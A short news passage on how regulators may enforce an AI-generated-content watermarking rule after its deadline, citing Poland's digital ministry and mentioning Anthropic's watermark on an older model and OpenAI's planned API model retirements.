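As of 4 December, two days after the deadline, it is too early to judge how strictly regulators will enforce the rule. As the deadline arrived, Poland's digital ministry told GeekWeek that marking methods should be effective, interoperable, reliable and suited to the state of the technology. Regulators will also consider the cost and the limits of each type of content, which gives providers of older models some room to argue that a weak watermark is the best they can do.

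They would have a harder time defending the absence of any watermark, because Anthropic has now added one to a model from early 2024. But a regulator that wants to test OpenAI's optional approach on an older model will have to move quickly, because OpenAI is due to remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API in a week and GPT-4o in just under six weeks.
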